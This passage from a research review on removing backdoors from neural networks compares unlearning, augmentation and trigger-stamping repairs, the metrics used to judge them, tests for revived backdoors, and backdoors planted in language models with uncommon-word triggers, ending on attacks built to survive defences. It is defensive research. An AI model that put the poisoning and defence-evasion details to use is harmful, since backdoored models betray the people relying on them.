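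Searching for perturbations also takes time. Twenty PGD steps and one training step need about 21 passes per image, while ordinary fine-tuning needs one, so an epoch on 2,500 images takes about as much computation as an ordinary epoch on the full training set. BI-BAU took 418 seconds on ResNet-18 and 947 seconds on a vision transformer, against 308 and 578 seconds for standard training. SAU uses only five search steps. In the SAU paper's tests on CIFAR-10, it took about 44 seconds on average to bring ASR below 5% while keeping accuracy above 85%, slightly less than I-BAU. BI-BAU also lost more accuracy on the transformer, averaging 8.1 points without the target label and reaching 22 points against Blend.

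### Random, stamped and adversarial images compared

Zhu and colleagues apply their two requirements only to adversarial images. Applying them to the other kinds of augmentation is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested all of them side by side. For a backdoor that turns frogs into aeroplanes, the comparison looks like this:

| Added image | Does the backdoored network answer "aeroplane"? | Would a clean network answer "frog"? |
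|---|---|---|
| Randomly altered | Rarely | Usually |
| Stamped with the real trigger | Yes | Yes |
| Stamped with a reconstructed trigger | Yes, if the search succeeded | Usually, if the pattern is small |
| Adversarially perturbed | Often | Not always |

Random alterations do little harm to accuracy, but they affect the backdoor only to the extent that they happen to resemble the trigger. This is consistent with NFT succeeding against Blend when it uses mixup and failing when it uses CutMix. Adversarial perturbations affect the backdoor more reliably, but some of them exploit weaknesses that a clean network would also have. Training on those changes how the network performs the clean task without helping to remove the backdoor, which fits the larger accuracy losses.

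Adversarial search works less well than knowing the trigger. Zhu and colleagues gave an idealised defender the real trigger, to be stamped on clean images that kept their true labels. Averaged over ten attacks, this left a clean accuracy of 87.35% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.44%, compared with 84.18% and 3.91% for BI-BAU without the target label. Stamping was better on both measures for nine of the ten attacks.

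A good reconstruction can narrow that gap. BTI-DBF recovers a trigger by separating it from the features the network uses for clean images, and then unlearns it. On Tiny ImageNet, it averaged 41.15% accuracy and 1.40% ASR over eight attacks. BI-BAU's individual results average about 41.1% accuracy and 4.4% ASR, although the paper prints an average ASR of 1.90%. On CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF had the higher average ASR of the two, at 16.83%, mostly because it failed against SIG.

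## Measuring how precisely a backdoor was removed

In *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, Karim and colleagues tested neural mask fine-tuning (NFT), which repairs a network with mixup, against the SIG attack. After the repair, the attack's stripes sent only 0.12% of test images to the target class, so by the usual measure NFT removed the backdoor almost completely. But they also measured how many striped images the network assigned to their true class, which was 55.18%. Nearly all the rest went to other wrong classes. The attacker can no longer make the network classify a frog as an aeroplane, but the stripes may still stop it from recognising the frog.

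### Where the triggered images go

Karim and colleagues call that 55.18% the label correction rate (LCR). Like ASR, it is measured on triggered images from outside the target class. The model classifies each of these images as the target class, its true class or some other class, so the three shares add up to 100%. Wu and colleagues use the same sum to judge how well a defence recovers the correct labels.

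These are the results for SIG on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last column is what remains after subtracting ASR and LCR from 100.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | LCR | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFT | 87.16 | 0.12 | 55.18 | 44.70 |
| I-BAU | 83.60 | 0.37 | 39.46 | 60.17 |
| FT-SAM | 85.38 | 0.90 | 57.64 | 41.46 |
| ANP | 81.92 | 1.04 | 53.35 | 45.61 |
| AWM | 83.57 | 4.12 | 44.51 | 51.37 |

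I-BAU has the second-lowest ASR but the lowest LCR. FT-SAM has a higher ASR than NFT but returns more images to their true class. SIG is NFT's worst case; its LCR was between 81.15% and 86.82% for the other five attacks in the comparison. For BadNets, the repaired network assigned 11.4% of patched images to a class that was neither their true class nor the attacker's target, but it also misclassified 9.2% of clean images, so the patch itself did little harm.

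Triggered accuracy is the share of all triggered inputs that the network classifies correctly, including those from the target class, which LCR excludes. This difference matters most when there are only two classes. Any non-target input that the network keeps out of the target class is then classified correctly, so LCR equals 100% minus ASR and adds no information. Triggered accuracy can still show when a trigger pushes inputs out of the target class, as apparently happened with LLaMA-2 after negative preference optimization.

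Neither measure separates the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the trigger on the input itself. Stripes across a whole photograph could confuse a network that has never seen a poisoned sample, and Karim and colleagues don't report how well a clean network classifies striped photographs. In text, the trigger's own effect is large. Chapagain and colleagues retrained networks on clean data only, and these classified 88% to 96% of texts correctly when the trigger was a word or phrase, but only 74% to 81% when it was a sentence structure.

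Dunnett and colleagues divide accuracy on triggered images after the repair by accuracy on clean images before it, then subtract the result from 1. A score of 0 is ideal, and NFT scores 0.07 against BadNets and 0.38 against SIG. Dividing by clean accuracy makes scores comparable across easy and hard datasets, but it relies on the assumption that a network without a backdoor would classify triggered images as accurately as clean ones.

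Chapagain and colleagues judge TICU by its distance from a retrained clean model, which avoids that assumption by comparing the two networks' triggered accuracies. A large gap means that the repaired network handles triggered inputs differently from a network that never had the backdoor. However, the two networks don't necessarily behave alike when the gap is small, because they can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. If both are right 79% of the time, they could still disagree on up to 42% of the inputs. Comparing their answers on each input would be stricter, but it would require a second retrained clean network to show how much disagreement is normal, since even clean networks sometimes disagree.

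### Why two numbers can't always rank two repairs

In Wei and colleagues' tests on the BadNets patch, NAD left a lower ASR than ANP (2.14% against 4.88%) but also lower accuracy (89.87% against 90.88%). Choosing between them requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in ASR.

Many papers adopt one without discussing it, by using the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER). *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) gives the formula:

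$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0,\Delta\text{ACC}) + 1}{2},$$

where $\Delta$ASR and $\Delta$ACC are the falls in ASR and clean accuracy. From a starting point of 95.03% ASR and 91.32% accuracy, NAD scores 0.957 and ANP 0.949. NAD wins because the formula counts a point of ASR as equal to a point of accuracy. Anyone who considers a point of accuracy worth more than 2.7 points of ASR should prefer ANP.

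That preference would be reasonable. Lost accuracy affects ordinary inputs all the time, whereas a remaining backdoor does harm only when someone uses the trigger. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, weighting the two equally is right only if a successful attack is about 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. This could be true for a road-sign recogniser but probably not for a model that sorts photo albums.

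DER also ignores triggered accuracy. NFT scores 0.992 against SIG and 0.981 against BadNets, so the repair that returned 55% of images to their true class rates higher than the one that returned 87%. The score in *InstantForget* does better here:

$$\text{ASR} + \max(0,\,0.90-\text{clean accuracy}) + \max(0,\,0.85-\text{triggered accuracy}).$$

Lower scores are better. When LCR is used in place of triggered accuracy, NFT scores 0.33 against SIG and 0.02 against BadNets, which reverses the order. The floors of 90% and 85% are still arbitrary and would make no sense on a dataset where a network without a backdoor is right 60% of the time.

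Tuning a defence with either score requires the real trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which detects and rejects suspicious inputs, reports results at the operating point with the highest DER, which a defender couldn't find without knowing the ASR. *InstantForget* more realistically uses one setting for all its attacks and random seeds, but checks that setting on triggered validation images.

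### Comparing along a curve

Most repairs have a setting that makes them stronger or weaker, and each strength gives a different pair of accuracy and ASR. Running a method at several strengths produces a curve, and two curves are easier to compare than two points. Here is an invented example, with clean accuracy and then ASR in per cent:

| Strength | Unlearning alone | Unlearning with augmentation |
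|---|---|---|
| Weak | 91 / 50 | 90 / 30 |
| Medium | 90 / 20 | 89 / 6 |
| Strong | 88 / 8 | 88 / 4 |

At medium strength, adding augmentation removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy by a point, so this setting alone doesn't show which method is better, and the two need to be compared at equal accuracy. At 90% accuracy, unlearning alone leaves an ASR of 20%, and the combination leaves 30%. At 89%, unlearning alone should leave about 14%, halfway between its neighbouring results, while the combination leaves 6%. Augmentation is therefore worth adding if the user can accept a two-point loss of accuracy, but not if they can accept only a little.

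Abdelraheem and colleagues plotted curves of this kind for gradient ascent and TBAR, with clean accuracy against the fall in ASR over successive epochs and similar amounts of computation for each method. The curves show how much more accuracy gradient ascent loses when it stops late, which a table with one row per method would not show.

A defender can't measure the true ASR but can measure clean accuracy, so a fair way to compare methods is to hold them to the same accuracy limit. Abdelraheem and colleagues did this in their tests with reconstructed triggers. They kept increasing the unlearning for about ten steps after the reconstructed trigger stopped working, because the real trigger was still weakening, but stopped if accuracy fell below the limit. Against BadNets on the smaller CLIP model, ascent ended with 60.41% accuracy and an ASR of 8.30%, while TBAR ended with 60.29% accuracy and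 an ASR of 0.33%. The ASRs can be compared directly because the accuracies are almost equal.

When a method has no convenient strength setting, the evaluator can create one afterwards. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) mixes the weights from before and after unlearning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

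Lowering $\alpha$ restores some of what the model lost. The evaluator adjusts $\alpha$ until every method retains the same amount of ordinary ability, then compares how much each has forgotten. *GRU* (2025) does this at three levels, with 85%, 90% and 95% of the original ability retained. The same procedure should work for backdoors. For TBAR, lowering $\alpha$ is equivalent to subtracting a smaller multiple of the task vector. For other methods, a mixed network may behave differently from one the method would produce at a weaker setting, so rerunning the method at that setting is safer when there is enough compute.

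### How researchers test defences

Much of the literature doesn't report enough for any of these comparisons. In *SoK*, Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences. An ASR is reported for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences, and clean accuracy for only 48%. At security conferences the figures are 80% and 39%. Some of these defences only detect backdoors, so clean accuracy matters less for them, but without it readers can't judge how precisely a repair removed a backdoor.

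The tests are also narrow. *SoK* reports in its introduction that about 73% of the defences are tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in its conclusion that about 73% are tested only on those datasets. Only about 20% use ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs. BadNets and Blend are the most common attacks, and the five most common all date from 2021 or earlier. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). *SoK* claims in its introduction that researchers "almost never" do this, which is inconsistent with that count.

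Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, 2,798 of them successfully, on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Results got much worse as the data got harder. NAD was among the best methods on MNIST, where it left an ASR of roughly 10% to 18% and kept accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100 with convolutional networks, ASR was about 25% and accuracy was between the mid-60s and mid-70s. On ImageNet-1K, NAD and I-BAU both reduced accuracy to almost nothing. Only Metasift, which picks out clean training samples, worked there, with an ASR of at most 1% and accuracy of 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, it left networks with only about 12% accuracy.

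The defences' settings probably explain much of that reversal. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimated several of them. The experiments are therefore a better guide to what happens when someone downloads the code and runs it on a new dataset than to what each method can achieve after careful tuning, which is difficult for a defender who can't measure ASR.

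The type of trigger also mattered more on harder data. On CIFAR-100, NAD and one other method cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 1% or less for patches and overlays while keeping 60% to 70% accuracy. But against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, the methods with the lowest ASR left accuracy below 10%.

ASR also varies by chance from run to run. Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. A difference of a few points in ASR from a single run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

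### An experiment that would answer the question

To find out whether augmentation makes unlearning more precise, a researcher could repair copies of the same backdoored network in four ways:

| | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Without unlearning** | Fine-tune on clean images | Fine-tune on clean images and altered copies |
| **With unlearning** | Fine-tune on clean images, with ascent on a forget set | Fine-tune on clean images and altered copies, with ascent on the same forget set |

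The network in the first cell has to be fine-tuned on clean images, because that training alone can weaken a backdoor. The main comparison is in the bottom row. The top row is still necessary because augmentation might remove the backdoor without ascent, which would make combining them pointless.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that all four networks have 90% clean accuracy. ASR is 80% after plain fine-tuning, 50% with augmentation, 20% with unlearning and 5% with both. Adding augmentation lowers ASR by 30 points (38%) without unlearning and by 15 points (75%) with it. Its benefit therefore shrinks alongside unlearning when measured in points, but grows when measured as a percentage. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results, because ASR can't fall below zero and subtraction tends to make the second of two good methods look weak.

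The comparison is fair only if the four versions share several things:

- They need the same clean images. In the NFT experiments, I-BAU and NAD had five times as many as NFT, which makes NFT's lead more impressive but its cause harder to identify.
- They need the same number of updates and the same amount of computation. NFT passed its 500 images through the network 100 times, and ANP did so 500 times. With adversarial augmentation, the search for perturbations should count as well.
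- They should train the same parameters, either masks or all the weights.
- They should have the same information about the trigger. If one version stamps a recovered trigger on clean images, the others should be able to use that trigger too.
- They need equal tuning. Abad and colleagues recommend default settings for every method or the same tuning effort for every method.

Both the attack and the repair should be run with several random seeds. Three seeds are too few when results vary as widely as they did for negative preference optimization on LLaMA-2. The average gap there was 12 points, with a standard error of about 8.

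The final test should use triggers that played no part in tuning, including triggers from new attacks and other patterns that activate the same backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* shows that such patterns can still work after unlearning has disabled the original trigger. The researcher should also repair some networks that have no backdoor, because a defender often only suspects that one is present. NFT lowered the accuracy of a clean CIFAR-10 network from 95.21% to 94.10%, and ANP lowered it to 92.28%.

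Existing ablations cover parts of this design. Comparing NFT with and without mixup covers most of the top row, with the data and masks held fixed. Karim and colleagues varied the regulariser's strength only with mixup on, so one of the two curves is missing, and they didn't measure LCR in that ablation. Neural Cleanse covers the top row for stamped triggers, but only at one strength.

The bottom row has far fewer results. The closest is for reconstructive neuron pruning, where augmentation lowered both ASR and accuracy. Without a curve, we can't tell whether the original method would have lowered ASR as much for the same loss of accuracy. The comparison between BAERASER and stamping tests ascent against augmentation but never combines them. Wei and colleagues' ablation of SAU has the right two-by-two design, but all four versions train on perturbed images. Chapagain and colleagues removed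 parts of their loss one at a time but never removed the triggered copies.

Falcao and Cordeiro ran the most complete set of comparisons, with five runs of each main one, but their networks had no backdoors and the augmentation wasn't limited to unlearning. One part of the study tested forgetting a whole class, which is a little closer to forgetting a trigger than forgetting random images is. Augmentation helped fine-tuning there, but it didn't help the method that assigns random labels and sometimes made it worse. So a benefit found with one unlearning method may not carry over to gradient ascent.

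The missing experiment would take little compute on CIFAR-10. Six attacks with ten seeds each require 60 backdoored networks, plus ten clean networks for comparison. Repairing each backdoored network in four ways at five strengths makes 1,200 repairs. At about half an hour per training run and two minutes per repair, the experiment would take a little over three days on one graphics card, not counting the tuning.

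## Whether removing a known trigger removes the backdoor

Nearly every attack success rate (ASR) so far measures the response to the attacker's own trigger. A repaired network that correctly classifies a frog with the white patch might still classify a frog with some other pattern as an aeroplane, or might relearn the patch from a handful of examples. Abad and colleagues tested the first possibility and concluded that removing a trigger does not remove the backdoor, but their experiments lack the control needed to support that conclusion. The evidence on relearning is stronger and counts against most repairs, though usually not against stamping the real trigger on correctly labelled images.

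### Other patterns that reach the target class

Abad and colleagues backdoored ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks with four attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, then repaired them by stamping the real trigger on 10% of the images and fine-tuning for five epochs. Clean accuracy changed little, and the trigger's attack success rate fell to about chance for every attack except the input-aware one. Next they searched, image by image, for an alternative trigger, which is a small pixel change that makes the repaired network predict the target label. The search often still worked very well.

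They found the same with two other repairs on CIFAR-10. One was NAD. The other was BAN, which fine-tunes the network while adversarially disturbing its neurons. These are the ASRs for ResNet-18, in per cent:

| Attack | After BAN: original trigger | After BAN: alternative triggers | After NAD: original trigger | After NAD: alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
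| Blend | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

Most of the figures for the original triggers are as low as they could be, since clean networks also score about 10% in these experiments, presumably because the test includes images of the target class. NAD had an unusual advantage because its teacher network was trained on the whole clean dataset. A defender with that much data could use the teacher network instead of repairing the backdoored one.

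The proposed explanation is that different patterns can move images into the same region of feature space. Just before its last layer, ResNet-18 summarises an image as 512 numbers, called features, and the last layer computes the class scores from them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so to a first approximation at least 2,560 independent changes to the pixels leave the features unchanged. Many different patterns can therefore have the same effect on the features as the white patch. On this view, the patch moves frogs, trucks and cats in roughly the same direction, into a region that the last layer classifies as "aeroplane". Stamping stops the patch from moving images into that region, but the region still exists and other patterns may move images there.

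Abad and colleagues estimated the direction by comparing average features with and without the trigger, then shifted the features of 100 clean images along it. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the trigger's full effect, and to nearly 100% at the full effect.

### Would a clean network be fooled too?

Any image classifier that can recognise aeroplanes has a region of features that it classifies as "aeroplane". Small targeted perturbations can push images into that region even in networks that nobody has poisoned, so the search needs a baseline from clean networks. Abad and colleagues trained clean networks for each dataset and architecture and found that the fixed triggers scored at chance on them, but they didn't run the search on those networks.

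Some of Abad and colleagues' results suggest that their search exploits more than the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the WaNet trigger worked on only 60.29% of images before any repair, while the search succeeded on 100%. For BadNets, a targeted search that used no information about the backdoor succeeded on 99.89% of images, compared with 99.78% for the version guided by the backdoor direction. Abad and colleagues argue that the guided version works through the backdoor because its perturbations align more closely with that direction. But they also show that the direction mainly raises the target class's score, so almost any perturbation that makes the model predict that class should align with it to some extent.

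Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, ran a similar search with the missing control. They kept the attacker's trigger and looked for one small extra perturbation, the same for every image, that would make it work again. These are the success rates, in per cent, averaged over attacks and, for the repaired networks, over six repairs:

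| Network and data | Clean networks | Repaired networks |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, traffic signs | 53.33 | 67.14 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 |
| Average | 61.72 | 79.31 |

Repaired networks are easier to fool than clean ones, by about 18 points on average, so part of the backdoor probably survives. But most of the success would have occurred without a backdoor, and the difference in the first row is only nine points. Some of the "repaired" networks had also kept their backdoors, since Neural Cleanse left four of the seven attacks untouched on CIFAR-10. In the 32 of 42 cases where the repair had brought ASR below 10%, the average is 92.1%, seven points above the clean networks. After I-BAU it was 84.77%, no higher than for a clean network.

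This greatly weakens the conclusion of Abad and colleagues. Their search fits a perturbation to each image, which is normally easier than finding one that works on all of them, so a clean CIFAR-10 network might well score as high as the 63% to 87% they found after BAN and NAD. If it did, those figures would reflect ordinary adversarial weakness rather than a leftover backdoor. They could have run the search on clean networks, and also on the nine other classes of each repaired network. If the target class, "aeroplane", were no easier to reach than "ship", there would be little reason to blame the backdoor.

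In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues ran into the same problem when perturbations they had designed to revive a backdoor also fooled clean networks. They added a penalty for fooling a network repaired with the real trigger, which they used as a substitute for a clean one. The new perturbations rarely worked on clean networks, but adding them to triggered images raised ASR by 66.13 points on average across five repairs. This is much better evidence that those repairs left part of the backdoor in place. It can't show the same for stamping with the real trigger, because the penalty selected perturbations that fail on networks repaired that way.

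### Relearning the backdoor from a few samples

Min and colleagues also asked how quickly a repaired network relearns its old trigger. If traces of the backdoor remain, a few poisoned samples should bring it back, while a clean network should learn little from them. They mixed between one and ten poisoned samples into a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned for five epochs, a procedure they call retuning. These ASRs, in per cent, are averages over four attacks on ResNet-18, with 5% of the original training data poisoned:

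| Network | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, never backdoored | 0.72 | 2.73 |
| Repaired by stamping the real trigger | 1.34 | 2.22 |
| ANP | 1.48 | 83.90 |
| I-BAU | 2.88 | 98.32 |
| FT-SAM | 3.02 | 87.26 |
| FST | 0.66 | 93.94 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.55 | 92.09 |
| PAM | 2.24 | 4.55 |

FST, which resets the last layer during fine-tuning, had the lowest ASR before retuning and one of the highest afterwards. A low ASR evidently doesn't show that a network will resist relearning the backdoor. The retuning test works only within a narrow range, though. Min and colleagues used five poisoned samples for BadNets because ten would also have raised the clean network's ASR significantly.

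The second row is the most relevant here, because the stamped network took as long to relearn the trigger as a network that had never seen it took to learn it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that stamping only hides a backdoor. However, the test favours stamping, because the poisoned samples carry the pattern that the network has just learned to ignore. Nobody seems to have retuned a stamped network on samples with an alternative trigger.

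Min and colleagues trace the difference to how far each repair moves the weights. They mixed the backdoored weights $\theta_b$ with the repaired weights $\theta_r$,

$$\theta_t=(1-t)\,\theta_b+t\,\theta_r,$$

and measured ASR at each value of $t$. For the ordinary repairs, ASR climbed past 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mix. The stamped network's ASR was still at most 2% there, and the backdoor stayed inactive until those weights made up over 80%. An ordinary repair seems to stop soon after the backdoor goes quiet, so a little training in the wrong direction is enough to undo it.

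Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), their own method, pushes the network further. It stamps clean images with triggers that BTI-DBF has reconstructed. The unusual step is where it computes the gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_b-\theta}{\|\theta_b-\theta\|}\right).$$

The point inside the brackets lies a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored network, where the trigger still has some effect. The loss there stays high after the current network has stopped responding to the trigger, so training continues. BTI-DBF and PAM used the same kind of reconstructed trigger and ended with almost the same average clean accuracy (92.63% and 92.68%), but retuning raised ASR to 92.09% for BTI-DBF and only 4.55% for PAM. Because both methods used the same kind of augmented images, the update rule accounts for nearly all of this difference. Min and colleagues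 set $\rho$ separately for different attacks, which a defender couldn't do, although they report that results change little above 0.3.

### A harder re-test

In the BI-BAU paper, Zhu and colleagues (a different group from Zhu, Liang and Wu) repeated the retuning test with ten attacks, including several whose triggers are hard to separate from ordinary features. The ASRs are averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

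| Repair | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Real trigger stamped | 0.44 | 10.04 |
| BI-BAU, target label unknown | 3.91 | 12.48 |
| BI-BAU, target label known | 3.97 | 16.74 |
| PAM | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| ANP | 17.07 | 51.35 |
| RNP | 27.22 | 52.98 |
| BTI-DBF | 25.49 | 68.33 |
| SAU | 10.83 | 77.73 |

They report in their introduction that retuning pushes ASR above 80% "in most cases" for BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU. Their detailed results show this in only 12 of 30 cases, and in some of those the repair had already failed. Min and colleagues found ASR above 80% in 16 of 20 cases. The two papers' results also differ sharply for ANP against BadNets, where ASR after retuning was 100% in the first and 3.60% in the second. Backdoors often revive in both papers, but how strongly depends on details that neither paper isolates.

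BI-BAU works almost as well as stamping even though it isn't given the trigger, but it loses about three points more clean accuracy. Its worst results were on the clean-label attacks SIG and Narcissus, which returned to 33.77% and 20.92%. On a vision transformer, BadNets returned to 54.98% when BI-BAU wasn't given the target label, but only to 0.76% when it was. The table has no row for clean networks, so it is unclear how much of the 12.48% a clean network would have learned from the same samples.

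Even knowing the real trigger isn't always enough to remove the backdoor. After stamping, eight of the ten attacks stayed at 2.6% or less, but ISSBA returned to 26.10% and Refool, the fake reflection, to 70.80%. ISSBA hides a different pattern in each image, but that alone may not explain its return, because the input-aware trigger also varies between images and stayed at 0.80%. With ISSBA and Refool, at least, a network can stop responding to a known trigger and still relearn it quickly.

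Measurements of a network's internal responses don't yet show clearly whether the backdoor is gone. Zhu, Liang and Wu compared how the neurons most affected by the trigger respond in repaired, backdoored and clean networks. They found that repaired networks often still resemble the backdoored one, and that backdoors were usually easier to reactivate by perturbing the trigger when the resemblance was closer. The BI-BAU paper uses a rescaled version of this measure, on which lower scores are supposed to mean that less of the backdoor remains. For WaNet, the scores didn't predict relearning. SAU scored 0.1765 and BI-BAU 0.1764, but retuning brought the SAU network back to an ASR of 96.10% and the BI-BAU network to 12.80%.

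### Language models in which unlearning spreads

Bouger and colleagues found backdoors that seem easy to destroy. They studied six language models with one to eight billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. The models carried up to eight backdoors at once, each triggered by a fixed sequence of uncommon words. For example, after "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", the model continued an English text in French.

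The backdoors came in four pairs. One pair switched the language to French or German, another made the text describe something positive or negative, a third forced upper or lower case, and the last made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Bouger and colleagues planted most of them with 50 steps of further pretraining, in which each trigger appeared in 1% of the texts. They then removed one backdoor at a time with the text version of stamping.

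In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The control run without triggers suppressed none of these backdoors, so this wasn't ordinary forgetting. The model's scores on three general benchmarks stayed within about a point of the control's.

The effect also spread between backdoors planted at different stages of training. Gaperon's developers planted its French and German backdoors during the original pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case one. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. A defender could therefore sometimes weaken an old, unknown backdoor by removing a newer, known one.

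Removing one backdoor doesn't always remove the others. The Bob and Alice backdoors still had an attack success rate near 100% after Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors of other kinds, even though removing Bob or Alice had some effect on those others. The researchers suggest that producing one fixed sentence relies on a broader or sturdier mechanism than changing the style of a text. Removing Bob also left the French backdoor nearly intact in the larger Llama model.

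A more serious limit is that the triggers look alike. A model that learns to ignore three strange words in the middle of an English sentence may have learned to ignore strange words in general. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this, and ran one test in which a row of ten owl emojis replaced the trigger for positive text. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, while removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the weak transfer to the choice of pair, since French had stronger links to the case backdoors. That may be right, but they didn't repeat the test with a case backdoor.

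To explain when unlearning spreads, they measure how much each part of the model (each attention head and each feed-forward block) changes its response to texts containing a given trigger. Let $d_\ell^{(b)}$ be the change in part $\ell$ when they remove the trigger's own backdoor $b$, and $d_\ell^{(b')}$ the change when they remove another backdoor $b'$. The distance between the two removals is

$$\sum_\ell \big|d_\ell^{(b')}-d_\ell^{(b)}\big|.$$

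When this distance was small, the untargeted backdoor had usually stopped working. For French in the larger Llama model, every successful removal ended with a distance below about 300. Across the six models, the rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR ranged from about 0.70 to 0.95.

The correlation doesn't establish what causes the spread. The measurement uses the model's activity just before it writes its next word, and that activity has to change when the next word changes from French to English. So a small distance could as easily be a result of suppressing the backdoor as a cause of it. The distance also measures only how much each part changed, so two removals that changed the same parts in different directions could look identical.

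### How the findings fit together

Bouger and colleagues tested fixed triggers planted before the repair, whereas Abad and colleagues used a search that adapted to the repaired network. A network can stop responding to every planted trigger and still have weaknesses that such a search will find, as clean networks do.

The results of stamping with the real trigger fit this reading well. For most attacks, the repaired network relearned the trigger about as slowly as a clean one, and the alternative triggers found afterwards may be just ordinary adversarial weaknesses. The Refool and ISSBA attacks are exceptions. The evidence that a backdoor survives is much stronger for repairs made without the trigger, because retuning revived those backdoors but barely affected clean networks.

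Similarity between triggers probably determines how far unlearning spreads from one to another. Earlier image results also suggest this: mixup, which blends images together, removed Blend, whose trigger is a faint overlay, but CutMix didn't. The eight language-model triggers were closely similar, so broad transfer among them is unsurprising. Model size could matter too, but no experiment here compares small image networks with large language models on the same test.

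### Whether more varied triggers would help

If unlearning one trigger also works against similar ones, training on a wider range of triggers should protect against more of them. Qiao and colleagues saw this with small patches, where training on a distribution of recovered triggers gave a far better worst-case result than training on a single one. However, those patches all had the same size and shape.

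Abad and colleagues tried more varied triggers, with poor results. They fine-tuned backdoored networks on correctly labeled images containing alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, these triggers still had an ASR of 97.70% for BadNets and 95.73% for Blend after the repair, and a fresh search found triggers that worked about as well. For the input-aware attack, the ASR was only 17.76%, but a plain search with the same limit on pixel changes had reached just 22.34% before the repair. The repair may have failed partly because each perturbation fits one image, so the network has no common pattern to learn to ignore. Abad and colleagues also computed the perturbations only once, on the unrepaired network, whereas adversarial training keeps recomputing them.

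Recomputing the perturbations isn't enough by itself. In the BI-BAU ablation, retuning brought ASR back to 65.67% after plain adversarial training, but only to 5.50% after the full method. Nearly all of that protection came from the terms that steer the perturbations and the weight changes towards the backdoor, since adding those terms alone held ASR at 6.82% after retuning. Both versions trained on many different perturbations, but the plain version lacked ones that resembled the trigger in their effect on the network.

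An undirected search can easily miss that effect. When Abad and colleagues looked for perturbations that caused any mistake, the backdoor's target class was among the least common predictions. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, it accounted for 1.03%, compared with about 10% if the predictions were spread evenly over ten classes. Their perturbations were smaller than those in most adversarial repairs, so the figure might be higher in practice. Still, a varied collection of adversarial images may contain very few that activate the backdoor.

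Bouger and colleagues propose a more promising version of the idea for language models, in which defenders plant their own backdoors and then remove them, hoping that the removal spreads to any that an attacker has planted. They come closest to testing this with the lower-case backdoor in Gaperon. They found that unlearning spread further at higher learning rates and when the known trigger appeared in a larger share of the texts. But they always removed one backdoor at a time, so they don't show whether using several triggers works better than using one.

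To test that, one would remove a mixture of word, emoji and sentence-structure triggers, then measure the ASR of a trigger whose form was not in the mixture. The total number of triggered texts would have to stay fixed, because extra exposure already increases the spread with a single trigger and could explain a better result.

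## Attacks designed to survive augmentation or exploit unlearning

Most attackers so far chose their triggers without knowing how anyone would try to remove them. An attacker who knows the defence can prepare for it while poisoning the data. Most published attacks of this kind target either augmentation or unlearning, and nobody seems to have designed one against a method that combines the two.

### Triggers that survive altered images

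A fixed trigger can be fragile. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with a 3×3 patch in one corner, then moved the patch by two or three pixels in the test images. ASR fell from 100% to below 50%. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who proposed anti-backdoor learning.)

They first used this weakness as a defence, by flipping or shrinking each image before the network classified it. They then tested an enhanced attack, in which the network had already met the trigger under the same kinds of alteration during training. These are the ASRs for ResNet-34, in per cent:

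| Attack | Image unaltered | Flipped | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| BadNets, enhanced | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Faint patch | 100 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Faint patch, enhanced | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
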